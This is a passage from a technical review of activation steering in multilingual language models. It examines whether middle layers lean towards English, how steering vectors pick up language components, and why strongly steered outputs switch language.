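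The result left open whether "book" in German and "book" in Spanish are the same thing inside the model. To find out, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for a concept over prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each vector is the sum of a concept part z_C and a language part z_ℓ, then

mean of (z_C + z_ℓ) = z_C + mean of z_ℓ

and the concept survives. If every language had its own version of the concept, the average would be a blur and translation should suffer. In fact the probability of the correct Chinese word went up. The same improvement appeared in five other models, including Llama 2 70B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

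This is strong evidence for shared concepts, at least for simple words that all the languages have, but it doesn't show that the shared part is neutral. If every version of "book" contained the same small component towards English, averaging would preserve it too.

Schut and colleagues took a question about a capital city in two languages and blended the model's internal states for the two versions. The answers were about as accurate as when each language was used alone, so the languages seem to share a representation of the fact. But Llama-3.1-70B, given a blend of German and English, was more likely to answer in English. This preference showed in the answers themselves, so the logit lens can't have produced it.

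Wu and colleagues also steered across languages. A vector built from the English words *Good* and *Bad* changed the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese texts about as effectively as one built from words in the text's own language, usually without much loss of fluency. They scored sentiment, fluency and relevance but not the language of the output, so the rate of language switching is unknown.

### Three readings and their predictions

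The evidence allows three interpretations of the middle layers. The model may use English as a pivot, settling on an English word and translating it later. The middle layers may instead represent concepts in a way that favours no language. Or they may hold shared concepts that lean towards English, as Wendler and colleagues proposed. All three are compatible with a normal Spanish answer without steering, but they imply different results when the middle layers are steered strongly.

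If the model pivots through English, the concept should appear in Spanish as long as the late translation step works. Once steering disrupts that step, the model should output untranslated English words. Almost any large enough disturbance, including a random vector, should cause this switch to English, whatever the concept.

If the model's middle layers are language-neutral, a model steered while writing Spanish should keep writing Spanish until the steering is strong enough to garble the text. A switch to fluent English would then need another explanation. The steering vector might contain English because of the texts used to build it, or the last layers might default to English, as Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

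The tilted reading is easiest to state with the sum used above. Suppose the concept part consists of a neutral component n and a small component t towards English:

h = n + t + z_ℓ

A steering vector for the concept adds αn + αt. As the strength α increases, αt grows while the Spanish part z_ℓ stays the same size, so at some strength the pull towards English exceeds the pull towards Spanish. The shift away from Spanish should be gradual, and the model may switch to English while its text is still fluent. Some concepts should cause switches at lower strengths than others, since t may be larger for some concepts.

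The formality experiment by Kialy and colleagues fits the English-leaning interpretation fairly well, since most switches were to English and happened while the text was still fluent. Steering toward informality caused more switches than steering toward formality, even though the formal settings went up to a larger α, so steering strength alone can't explain the difference. The difference may still come from how the vector was built, since a vector that accidentally encoded some English would behave the same way.

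A switch to English is therefore weak evidence for any single explanation. A better test would compare concept vectors with random control vectors in both an English-dominated and a Chinese-dominated model. If the representations' lean towards the dominant language causes the switches, concept vectors should cause more of them than random vectors do, and the Chinese-dominated model's output should tend towards Chinese.

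Some AI systems visibly use English as a pivot. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studies agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, and finds that they translate the task into English and plan in English. Qwen3 used 50.5% of its tool calls for translation. When output length was held equal, removing the translation step made the agents' behaviour less consistent across languages, except in the model that translated least. When instructed to reason in the language of the task, the agents complied less than 1% of the time. However, these agents write the English out as text, so their behaviour is weak evidence about the form of the vectors in the middle layers.

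### Does the logit lens exaggerate English?

The logit lens expresses every vector as tokens from the model's vocabulary. In many vocabularies, a common English word is one token, while its counterpart in another language is split into several. A concept might then appear as English because no other single token expresses it. Wendler and colleagues avoided the simplest form of this problem by choosing Chinese words that are single tokens, and English still appeared first when the model translated. But when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese token rose as early as the English one. In German, French and Russian, where between 13% and 55% of the test words were single tokens, English rose first even in the repetition task. So tokenisation probably explains part of the effect.

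Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested the instrument directly. They compared the ordinary logit lens with two other methods on the same vectors, in up to 12 models and 27 languages:

- The tuned lens first applies a correction, learned separately for each layer, that makes the vector resemble the model's final state.
- A geometric method ignores the vocabulary. It records where texts in each language lie in activation space and asks which language's region a new vector is most likely to belong to.

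The ordinary logit lens showed the most English, while the other two methods more often indicated the language of the task. The gap was especially wide in Llama-3.1, where the third quarter of the layers still looked strongly English through the logit lens but the geometric method already favoured the prompt's language.

The English may still have been there. The tuned lens learns to predict the final state, so it may replace a temporary English stage with the language of the answer, which is why Wendler and colleagues chose not to use it. The geometric method learns its regions from texts in each language, so it can detect traces of the prompt's language even if the model no longer uses them. It did find English in some models, including Aya-23, which shifted markedly but temporarily towards English partway through its layers. Bayazit and colleagues stress that there is no ground truth for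 checking the three methods, and they didn't test any of them by changing the vectors.

The raw logit lens probably overstates how English the middle layers are. Evidence that doesn't depend on the lens still shows some lean toward English, both in the connections to English output words in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in the preference for English when Schut and colleagues blended two languages. Each finding comes from a single model, and the size of the lean is much less certain than its existence.

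### Models with a different dominant language

Wu and colleagues found that models trained mostly on other languages need not lean towards English, which suggests that English has no privileged place in language models as such. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, the middle layers were closer to Chinese tokens even when the input was English. In BLOOM, whose training languages are more evenly balanced, no language clearly dominated, and the closest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. Matching English and Chinese sentences still had similar vectors in BLOOM, so a model can share meanings across languages without expressing them in any one language.

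Bayazit and colleagues report a similar gradient among newer models. In a translation task with no English in the prompt, English remained a strong competitor in Llama-2, a weaker one in Aya-23, and weaker still in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. When the geometric method assigned Apertus's vectors to a language other than the prompt's, that language was almost never English. Further training to follow instructions, which often uses less multilingual data, had little effect on these patterns.

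The lean thus seems to follow the training data, so steered models should be expected to fall back to English only if they were trained mainly on English. Many widely used open models come from Chinese developers and were also trained on a lot of Chinese text, so they could plausibly lean towards Chinese or towards both languages.

### Do larger models keep languages more separate?

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, compared small and large versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 on multiple-choice questions in up to 122 languages. At regular intervals through the layers, they used the logit lens to compare the probability of the answer choices in the language of the question with the probability of the same choices in English:

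log ratio = log [p(answers in the prompt's language) / p(answers in English)]

In the smaller models the ratio fell below zero in the middle layers, so English was ahead. In Gemma 2 27B the prompt's language was ahead from layer 22 on. In plots of the 9B model's activations, most languages lay close together between layers 18 and 38, while in the 27B model they overlapped only partly and then separated into clusters. Lim and colleagues conclude that larger models work more in a separate subspace for each language. In many of their tests, the further a language's processing lay from English, the less accurate the answers were.

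This conflicts with two other results. Anthropic found more shared features in its larger model, and Schut and colleagues found the most English in Gemma-2-27B. Lim and colleagues found the least English in the same size of Gemma. The methods differ enough to explain some of this. Schut and colleagues counted a word if its English equivalent appeared in the readings, even if another language was stronger overall. Lim and colleagues compared total probabilities, and their prompts listed the answer choices in the language of the question but not in English. This may have favoured the prompt's language, since Wendler and colleagues had found that the input language's probability rises earlier when a model can copy a word from the prompt. Anthropic counted shared features and didn't measure closeness to any vocabulary, so its larger model could have many shared features and still clearly represent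 the language it is working in.

The implications for steering are unclear. A stronger representation of Spanish in the middle layers should make it harder for steering to switch a Spanish answer to another language. But in a model with separate subspaces, a concept vector built from English texts may also contain more English-specific information. Lim and colleagues deliberately steered their models towards English. This improved the small models' answers and helped the large models much less, but the answers were multiple-choice letters, which can't show whether the output language changed.

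### Script inside the model

A model could in principle store "Hindi" and "Devanagari" separately and combine them when it writes. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked for such a separation in two Llama and two Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They selected neurons and SAE features that are active mainly on one language. Then they converted the same sentences into Latin letters with transliteration software and repeated the selection. For each pair of sets they computed

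overlap = units in both sets / units in either set

These units depend on script as well as language. For languages not normally written in Latin letters, the overlap between the units for text in the usual script, such as Hindi in Devanagari, and those for romanised text was typically below 0.3. Romanised text also shared almost no units with English, despite using the same alphabet, so romanised Hindi has largely its own set. Removing the accent marks from the romanised text was enough to change the set again.

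Scrambling the word order had much less effect. In Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the languages written in Cyrillic, the overlap with normal text often exceeded 0.7. The units apparently respond to characters and words more than to grammar. The few neurons that stayed active in both scripts carried more information about grammar and language family, so they do represent something more abstract than script.

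Verma and colleagues also tested the script-bound neurons in Llama-3.2-1B by replacing the activity of those tied to Hindi in Devanagari with its average on English text. The model switched to fluent English, so the resulting drop in perplexity to 31% of its normal value doesn't indicate an improvement. Replacing the neurons common to both scripts changed perplexity by only about 5%. In Llama-3-8B, interfering with the Devanagari neurons instead raised perplexity almost eightfold, so a clean switch to English isn't the only possible outcome.

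The findings are limited because software transliteration differs from how people write Hindi in Latin letters online, and romanised text is rarer in training data. However, the larger models could translate romanised text reasonably well, so the separation isn't simply a failure to understand it. The selection also picks units that favour one language, which excludes shared concept features by design. Script-bound language units can therefore coexist with shared concepts in the middle layers.

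Script and language are therefore not independent in these models. Each combination, such as Hindi in Devanagari or Hindi in Latin letters, seems to have much of its own machinery. This is compatible with the experiment by Gurgurov and colleagues in which steering moved a Hindi answer into Latin letters, since a vector can change the combination while leaving the shared meaning intact. The separate machinery also suggests that a model steered into writing Hindi in Latin letters may be no closer to an English answer than before.

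## How a concept vector comes to carry a language

A steered Spanish answer may turn into English because the model's middle layers are biased toward English. The steering vector can also have an English component, either because of the texts the engineer used to build it or because the model represents the concept close to English words.

### The language term in a difference of means

Dumas and colleagues treated an activation as the sum of a concept part and a language part. With a remainder r for everything else about a text, such as its style and length, the sum becomes

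h = z_C + z_ℓ + r

Schut and colleagues assume much the same for facts. They model the activation for "capital of Canada" as an Ottawa part plus an English part, and the activation for its Dutch translation as the same Ottawa part plus a Dutch part.

A difference of means subtracts each part separately. If Δ stands for the average over the positive set P minus the average over the negative set N, then

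v = Δz_C + Δz_ℓ + Δr

The engineer wants only Δz_C. The language term Δz_ℓ depends on the mix of languages in the two sets. If language k makes up a share pₖ of P and qₖ of N, then

Δz_ℓ = Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ) zₖ

This term is zero when each language makes up the same share of both sets. It is zero whether both sets are entirely English or both are half English and half Spanish, so using English texts doesn't by itself put English into the vector.

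Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, built matched vectors of this kind to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. One such question might be about the nationality of someone with two passports. Each contrast pair used one English multiple-choice prompt with two answers, the one the model prefers in English and the one it prefers in the other language. Both sides are in English, so the language term should cancel, even though the vector is about a difference between languages. Manev converted all answers to English before scoring them, so the scores don't show whether any were originally in Bulgarian.

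Now suppose that all the texts about the sea are in English, while the neutral texts are 80% English and 20% Spanish:

Δz_ℓ = z_en − (0.8 z_en + 0.2 z_es) = 0.2 (z_en − z_es)

The sea vector keeps a fifth of the difference between English and Spanish. Steering with it at strength α = 5 therefore covers the whole distance from average Spanish text to average English text, and α = 50 covers ten times that distance. In general, steering covers the full distance at α = 1/(p − q), where p and q are the English shares of the two sets, so at α = 50 a mismatch of two percentage points is enough to cover it.

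These figures are for a vector at its original length. Many engineers scale v to length 1 and then use a larger α, but this keeps the same proportion of concept to language because scaling shrinks both parts equally. The language part would change sign if the neutral texts had been the more English set. The sea vector would then push a Spanish answer away from English, and a negative α would push it toward English.

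### What balanced sets leave in the vector

Matching the languages removes Δz_ℓ but not Δr. Suppose the sea texts are chat answers and the neutral texts are newspaper articles, with each set half English and half Spanish. The vector then also contains the difference between chat answers and articles. If the model saw chat answers mostly in English during training, that difference may point towards English.

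An empty prompt, one of the two baselines that Taimeskhanov and colleagues used, is even riskier because the engineer doesn't choose what the model writes. The model might produce English prose or program code, which may not match the positive set. Schut and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. For a word with a natural opposite, such as *good*, they could subtract sentences containing the opposite. *Thermodynamics* has no opposite, so they subtracted a general set of sentences, which differ from sentences about thermodynamics in more than topic. Pairing two answers to the same question avoids most of these mismatches.

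Even a perfect baseline can't remove English from a concept vector if the model's representation of the concept is itself biased towards English. For example, if the model's direction for informality is close to its direction for English slang, the Spanish and English texts in the positive set both add the same bias to the vector, and rebalancing them doesn't remove it.

A similar problem arises if the additive model is wrong and the concept part differs between languages. A vector computed from English texts would then contain the English version of the concept. The language term would cancel, but the vector might still fit Spanish answers badly.

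### Checking a vector for language

An engineer can check a concept vector v for a language component before generating any text. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) describes the usual way to build a language direction d, which is to average the activations over all ordinary tokens in the target language and subtract the average over all other languages. The engineer then calculates the cosine similarity between v and d. As with overlapping SAE features, the shift towards the language is α · ‖v‖ · cos(v, d). Dividing this shift by ‖d‖ gives its size as a multiple of the distance between the two averages.

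Whether a cosine is large depends on how large cosines between unrelated directions usually are. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, Kialy and colleagues found an average absolute cosine of 0.0195 between their informal-style features and randomly chosen SAE features. By that standard, a cosine of 0.1 between a concept vector and an English direction would be clearly above chance.

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that a vector for concise answers was close to orthogonal to the average language vector throughout the model's depth. It also found that vectors for different languages had cosines of about 0.6 to 1.0 with each other in the early layers, but much lower ones near the output. A late-layer concept vector could therefore be orthogonal to the average and still point partly towards one language, so it's safer to compare it with each language's vector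 separately.

The other check is to multiply v by the unembedding matrix and see which tokens it promotes. If a sea vector promotes *waves* and *ocean* but not *olas* or *mar*, it favours English words for the sea. This check has the same limits as the logit lens.

For vectors made of SAE features, the engineer should also check each feature, because one can be enough to change the language. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) steered with a single feature per language and obtained French, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese instead of English in up to 90% of cases. A vector averaged from ten orthogonal features of equal length has a cosine of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with each of them. If one of the ten is a stray language feature, steering with the vector scaled to length 1 at α = 100 adds about 32 in that feature's direction.

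### Informal style in nine languages

Kialy and colleagues built a vector that should have no language term, and most of the switches they saw were still to English. They collected 8,621 examples of words with both a literal and a slang meaning, in English, Hebrew and Russian. The English word *fire*, for instance, appears in a sentence about the London fire and in one that calls a film "straight fire". For each SAE feature i, and separately for each language, they calculated

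Δᵢ = P(feature i active | slang) − P(feature i active | literal)

Comparing the same words within one language removes the language from the contrast. The team then took the 100 features with the highest Δᵢ in each language and kept those on all three lists, which left ten at layer 20. When the team shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the overlap averaged 0.74 features and never exceeded seven. The shared core is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, since another 210 features appeared on only one language's list.

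The steering vector is the average of the ten decoder directions, scaled to length 1 and added at every generated token. It also worked in the six test languages not used to select the features, where average formality on a 0-to-1 scale fell from 0.548 at α = −150 to 0.245 at α = 100. GPT-4o-mini assigned the scores, which correlated moderately (0.62) with human ratings.

The words were often local slang. When given a sentence about a film to complete, the steered model wrote *бомба* (literally "bomb", here "a blast") in Russian and an equivalent expression in Hebrew. So the later layers can express this vector in the language of the prompt.

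The vector still tends to promote English words. Kialy and colleagues multiplied the features' decoder directions by the unembedding matrix and found that the two strongest shared features promoted *dudes*, *guys*, *vibes* and *swag*. English was one of the three source languages, which could explain this result, but features found without relying on English gave similar ones. One feature separates slang from literal use in Hebrew and Russian but not at all in English, and it promotes *stuff*, *stupid*, *crazy* and *gonna*. Another, which appears only on the Russian list, promotes *amazing*, *fantastic* and *good*.

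Kialy and colleagues attribute this to an English bias in the unembedding matrix, and suggest that the shared features may work partly as a hub anchored in English. The SAE is another possible source. Schut and colleagues avoided ready-made SAEs because developers train them mostly on English text. Such an SAE may represent Russian slang with the closest English-leaning direction, even if the model has a more neutral one. Repeating the analysis with an SAE trained on balanced multilingual text would help separate the two explanations.

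Overall retention was about 90%, so roughly 108 of the 1,080 completions switched. Kialy and colleagues don't report a rate for each steering strength, but 180 of the completions were unsteered. Steering added at most about 12 percentage points to the switching rate, which would require that none of those 180 switched. If they switched as often as the steered completions, steering had no effect on average, and if they switched more often, steering reduced switching.

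The switches were also unevenly spread across languages. Hebrew, Russian and Japanese each had retention above 95%, so together they accounted for at most about 18 switches. English prompts probably accounted for few, because switches usually go to English, which is already the expected language there. That leaves about 90 to 108 switches for German, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic, or 15% to 18% of their completions. Hebrew and Russian may have had high retention partly because they were source languages for the features, but Japanese was not a source language.

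The higher switching rate on the informal side is consistent with the vector having an English component. Informal steering (positive α) would add that component, while formal steering (negative α) would subtract it and push a Thai completion away from English. Kialy and colleagues explain the switching slightly differently, as a pull from the model's English-dominated informal style. Measuring the cosine similarity between their vector and an English direction would test both explanations, as would scoring the language of outputs steered with their random vectors.

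### Topic vectors from five languages

Schut and colleagues asked whether a concept vector's source language matters. They chose 72 words, among them *animal*, *sea* and *thermodynamics*, with ten example sentences and ten open-ended prompts per word in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. They used the sentences to build a topic vector for each word in each language. They then steered with two vectors at once, a topic vector weighted 5 and a language vector for the desired output language weighted 10. The Dutch language vector, for example, is the average over Dutch sentences minus the average over English ones.

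The English topic vectors worked best overall and were the least sensitive to the choice of layer. Schut and colleagues count the English vectors' advantage as evidence for an English-centred space.

That is plausible, but English vectors may also be cleaner because English words are split into fewer tokens. In Llama-3.1-70B's tokenizer, the test words average 1.39 tokens in English and between 1.80 and 2.12 in the other languages. A single-token word may produce a sharper contrast than a word split into several tokens, whichever language the model uses internally.

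The experiment is weaker evidence about switching than its design suggests. A steered sentence counted as a success if it contained the target word and didn't stutter or become incoherent, but its language wasn't checked separately. In the dataset, 14 words are spelled the same in English and Dutch, and about as many are spelled the same in English and French. An English sentence containing *water* could therefore count as a success for Dutch.

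The language vector would also have hidden most switches. Suppose a topic vector contains a leftover of s times the gap from Dutch to English, and the engineer adds both vectors at the same layer. The total language shift is then

10 (z_nl − z_en) + 5s (z_en − z_nl) = (10 − 5s)(z_nl − z_en)

The output moves towards English only if s is greater than 2, meaning the leftover is more than twice as large as the gap between the two languages. In the worked example above, s was 0.2. An English topic vector used alone might well turn Dutch sentences into English, and this experiment wouldn't show it.

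The similarity between topic vectors is more informative. Vectors for the same word from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. If two such vectors consist of a common part and two unrelated leftovers of equal length, each leftover is half as long as the common part. Some of the leftover will be noise, since each vector was computed from few sentences. But adding the corresponding language vectors brought the topic vectors closer together, so some of it is related to language. Under a strictly additive model, contrasts within a single language should have removed this language-related part.

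### One trait in 31 languages

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) tested the additive model on a character trait, the assistant persona, which is a language model's normal manner when nobody has asked it to play a role. They put 50 questions to Qwen3-32B, once without a role and once for each of 30 roles, such as doctor, alien or soldier.

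The persona vector is the average activation without a role minus the average with one. The team computed a separate vector for each of 31 languages, translating the roles and questions each time.

The concept vectors differed widely between languages. They should have been roughly the same, because both sides of each contrast use the same language and the language term should cancel. Cosine similarity to the English vector averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish (an angle of about 24 degrees) to 0.378 for Swahili (about 68 degrees).

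Noise explains little of this. The vectors from two independent English runs had a cosine of 0.969, and those from two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886. Even if the underlying English and Swahili vectors were identical, this much noise would lower their cosine only to about √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93. Yoo and colleagues found that similarity to English rises with a language's share of the web, averaging 0.577 for languages with few web pages, 0.777 for the middle group and 0.846 for those with many. A different way of building the persona vector gave the same order but higher values, from 0.713 to 0.918, so the exact figures depend on the method.

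Chinese is the exception. It has plenty of web text, but its vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.62 with the English one and was the longest of all 31. Qwen's developers are Chinese, and training on Chinese data may have given the model a somewhat different concept of an assistant.

The concept part of an activation thus depends on the language, at least for this trait and model. The English persona vector may still contain no push towards English, because the Swahili vector could differ from it in ways unrelated to the choice of language. The comparison also assumes that the model answered in the language of the question. If it answered some Swahili questions in English, and did so more often with a role than without one, the Swahili vector would again contain a language term.

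These vectors promote words from particular languages, though the simple token check can miss this. The plain logit lens gave nothing readable in any of the 31 languages, so Yoo and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which also estimates how the later layers transform a small change at the middle layer. For every language except Chinese, the word direction it selected first was one of five English nouns, most often *recommendations* or *policies*. Chinese literary words dominated the opposite end, where the word for "eternal" ranked among the first in 27 languages. For the Chinese vector, the opposite end was casual English such as *really*, *maybe* and *guys*.

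In this model, plain assistance may therefore lie close to English office vocabulary, and role-play close to Chinese fiction. If so, steering a German answer away from the assistant persona might produce Chinese words, even though both sides of the contrast were in German. Yoo and colleagues didn't test this prediction and regard the word rankings as noisy.

### A case where the language held

*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (Song, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses a contrast that seems almost certain to cause switching. The researchers wanted models to solve problems in Korean, Thai, Vietnamese and Swahili as well as they do in English or Spanish, so they compared correct English solutions with incorrect Korean ones to the same problems. One side is entirely English and the other entirely Korean, so p − q equals 1, and an ordinary difference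 of means would contain the whole gap between the two languages.

Their method first lists the SAE features that are the most active at some token of a correct English solution but at no token of the matching Korean ones. It then ranks these features from most to least common, by the number of English solutions in which they occur, drops the top half, and keeps those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the ranking. Finally, it weights each remaining feature by the difference between its average activation in correct English and correct Korean solutions.

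Steering hardly changed the output language. Song and colleagues used GlotLID to identify the language of each sentence-like segment, with and without steering, in 40 combinations of model, benchmark, source language and target language. In 37 of them, the share of segments in the target language changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. The table below lists the three exceptions and, for comparison, two ordinary cases.

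| Model and benchmark | Source of the vector | Target language | Segments in the target language, unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH500 | Spanish | Vietnamese | 99.0% | 89.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH500 | Spanish | Thai | 97.6% | 93.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MGSM | Spanish | Swahili | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH500 | English | Vietnamese | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MGSM | English | Thai | 72.0% | 71.2% |

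Both clear losses come from Spanish vectors on the harder mathematics benchmark. In the Vietnamese case, the share of segments identified as Vietnamese fell by 9.3 points, but the share of whole answers fell by only 2.9, so many of the switches were stray sentences in otherwise Vietnamese answers. In the last row, more than a quarter of Qwen's segments weren't in Thai, but the share was nearly as high in the unsteered baseline.

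The filter probably explains much of the stability. The first step favours English-specific features because they are active in the English solutions and absent from the Korean ones. But a feature that marks English text would occur in nearly every English solution and rank near the top, so the second step would drop it. Of the 28 features that remained for English and Korean, 25 were active in both languages, including features for quantity and equality. The other three responded to the English words *of*, *the* and *to*, so the filter didn't remove every English-specific feature.

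Song and colleagues also steered with the most frequent features without the filter, and accuracy fell below the unsteered level in Thai, Korean and Vietnamese. This fits the idea that the frequent features carry unwanted content. But they report language shares only for the filtered vectors, so it is unclear whether the unfiltered ones also switched the language.

### Why the results differ

Kialy et al. and Song et al. both steered Gemma-2-9B-IT at layer 20 with SAE features, adding the vector only during generation. Differences in model or layer therefore can't explain why one study found switches in about 10% of completions and the other found almost no change.

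Part of the gap may not be real, because Song and colleagues compare steered with unsteered output, while the 10% includes any switching the model does without steering. The prompts also differ. A mathematics problem with instructions in Korean gives the model a long stretch of Korean to continue, whereas Kialy and colleagues gave it only the first few words of a sentence, which do less to establish the language.

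The concept itself probably also affects how much switching a vector causes. Informality is largely a matter of word choice, and the features for it promote English slang. Quantity and equality are less tied to the words of one language, and much of a mathematical solution is numbers and symbols. If this is right, vectors for humour or politeness should cause more switching than vectors for arithmetic, even at the same relative strength.

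Steering strength could also explain the difference. Kialy and colleagues used fixed values up to 150 on a vector of length 1, whereas Song and colleagues scaled each feature by a difference in average activation, which is small for a feature that is active on few tokens. A small language component may have no effect at low strength but determine the output language at high strength.

An experiment could separate these causes by testing both vectors on both sets of prompts, with each vector scaled to the same fraction of the activation's length. If the informal vector still caused more switches on the Korean mathematics problems, the concept would be the likely reason. If the difference disappeared, the prompts or the steering strength would better explain the original result.

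## What very strong steering does to the choice of the next token

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out how token probabilities change as the steering strength α grows, first in a simplified model and then for real transformers. They didn't study languages, but their results help explain how foreign words can become more likely than the expected ones, and why the prompt's language eventually stops mattering.

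### Why most tokens rise and then fall

In the simplified model, steering multiplies the probability of each token z by an exponential factor and then rescales all probabilities so that they add up to 1:

p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

Here p(z) is the probability of token z without steering. M(z) measures how typical z is of the concept. It is the average log-probability of z after texts that show the concept, minus the average after texts that don't.

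The rate of change follows from this formula:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · (M(z) − average M)

The average weights each token by its current probability, so it rises with α as tokens with a high M take up more of the total probability. A token gains probability while its M is above the average and loses it once the average passes its M. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the resulting curve a bump. Only the tokens with the highest M keep rising at every strength, and only those with the lowest keep falling. Words unrelated to the concept peak earlier than related ones, so there can be a range of strengths where concept words are common and the output hasn't yet collapsed onto a few tokens.

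The proof makes three strong assumptions: the vocabulary divides into separate groups, one per concept; each context contains words from only one group; and the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly. A word like *amor* breaks the first assumption because it belongs to both the words for love and the words of Spanish. The theorem therefore doesn't cover languages, although the same arithmetic can produce a language switch.

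### Three words for love

Suppose a model is writing in Spanish and an engineer adds a vector for love after the last layer, just before the model computes its token scores. Three of the candidates are *amor*, *love* and 爱, the Chinese word for love. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, let their scores be (the numbers are invented):

amor: 6 + 0.7α

love: 2 + 1.0α

爱: 0 + 1.1α

The first number in each line is the score without steering, which depends on the prompt. The number in front of α depends only on how well the token's row in the unembedding matrix lines up with the steering vector. *Amor* starts with a much higher score than the others because the text so far is Spanish, but steering raises its score the least.

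*Love* draws level with *amor* when 6 + 0.7α = 2 + 1.0α, at α ≈ 13.3. 爱 draws level with *love* when 2 + 1.0α = 1.1α, at α = 20. Spanish therefore leads up to about 13.3, English from there to 20, and Chinese above 20. If the vocabulary held only these three tokens, their probabilities would be:

| α | amor | love | 爱 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 15 | 27% | 45% | 27% |
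| 20 | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 27% | 73% |

The probability of *love* rises to a peak of about 48% near α = 17.7 and then falls. The probability of *amor* falls from the start only because no other token in this example gets a smaller boost from steering. In a full vocabulary, where most words have little to do with love, it would rise before falling.

The vector in this example promotes the right concept in all three languages, but slight differences in slope change the language of the most likely word twice. A measure of how much the text is about love would miss both changes because it would count all three words. Sampling can also produce foreign words well before they become the most likely. At α = 10, *amor* is still the most likely word, but a third of random draws would give one of the other two.

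The order in which the languages appear also depends on the prompt. If a longer Spanish text gave *amor* a starting score of 8, all three words would tie at α = 20, and the highest-scoring word would change directly from Spanish to Chinese as α increased.

### Why the prompt stops mattering

For real transformers, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove what happens as α grows without limit. Their Proposition 4.1 says that the scores approach

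y → LN(v) Wᵀ

where v is the steering vector, LN the final normalisation and W the unembedding matrix. The prompt doesn't appear in this expression, so neither its content nor its language has any influence at the limit.

The proof follows the steered vector through the model. Let h be the residual stream at the steered layer, and let R(α) be the sum of everything the later layers add. After the last layer, the stream is

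h + αv + R(α)

R(α) depends on α because the later layers take the steered vector as input. But each layer first normalises its input, which removes the vector's length. The amount each layer adds therefore stays below a fixed bound however large α becomes, while the steering term grows without bound.

The final normalisation also ignores length, so dividing the stream by α makes no difference to the result:

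LN(h + αv + R(α)) = LN(v + (h + R(α))/α)

As α grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero and only LN(v) remains, so the next-token scores approach LN(v)Wᵀ. When α is large and negative, they approach LN(−v)Wᵀ for the same reason.

As steering becomes very strong, the choice of the next token approaches what the logit lens gives for the steering vector v alone, so checking which tokens v promotes also predicts the model's output. With Kialy and colleagues' informality vector, that output would probably be English slang, even after a Hebrew prompt.

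The result requires that each layer normalises its input, as most current models do, and that the steering vector is nonzero at every position in the prompt. With LayerNorm, an older kind of normalisation that also subtracts the average entry, the vector's entries also can't all be equal. The result holds for any vector that meets these conditions, including a random one. So when the prompt stops affecting the next token, this isn't evidence about the concept, although the tokens the model produces instead do depend on the vector.

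It also gives no number for "large". The push αv has to be much longer than h and R(α) together. Based on the activation lengths that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured, a vector v of length 1 at α = 1000 gives a push almost 29 times as long as h in Llama-3.1-8B. The same push is shorter than h in Qwen3-1.7B, so the prompt could matter a great deal there.

### What happens to the text at the limit

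If the engineer steers every position, including the tokens the model has just written, the limiting scores are the same at every step. The model then draws each token from the same distribution, regardless of the tokens before it. It can't form a sentence because a verb has to fit its subject and the second half of a word has to fit the first.

This limit therefore can't explain a fluent English answer to a Spanish question. Most of the switches that Kialy and colleagues saw happened in fluent text, so the context still mattered at those strengths. Overtaking, as in the three-word example, is a likelier explanation for these switches than the complete loss of the prompt.

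When only the prompt is steered, the proposition applies directly to the first new token, because that token comes from the last prompt position. Later tokens come from positions without an added vector. At layers below the steered one, these positions can still read the original Spanish prompt through attention, so some information about its language may return.

Normalisation divides the whole vector by its length, which multiplies all three scores in the three-word example by the same positive number. Their order is therefore unchanged, and the crossings stay at 13.3 and 20. (GPT-2's normalisation also adds a fixed offset, which could move them.) The gaps between the scores do change. Suppose the unsteered vector is ten times as long as the steering vector and at a right angle to it. Normalisation then multiplies the scores by 10/√(100 + α²), and they approach 7, 10 and 11 as α grows.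 The probabilities approach 1% for *amor*, 27% for *love* and 72% for 爱, whereas without normalisation 爱 would approach 100%. So even very strong steering can leave a mixture of languages in the output.

The example leaves out the effect of the later layers. When the engineer steers at a middle layer, R(α) also changes the scores, so they no longer change linearly with α and two words might swap ranks more than once. The example also leaves out words that consist of several tokens and the rest of the vocabulary, where a punctuation mark may score higher than all three words.

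### The tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, mostly by steering a middle layer. They recorded the most likely next tokens at a steering strength of α = 200 and traced how the probability of each changed as α increased. Most rose and then fell, and a few rose throughout, as predicted. The models' prediction error on a million tokens of web text also matched the predictions. Near zero, the increase in error was roughly proportional to the square of α, so doubling a small α roughly quadruples the increase. The error levelled off at high strengths, where the output no longer depends on the input.

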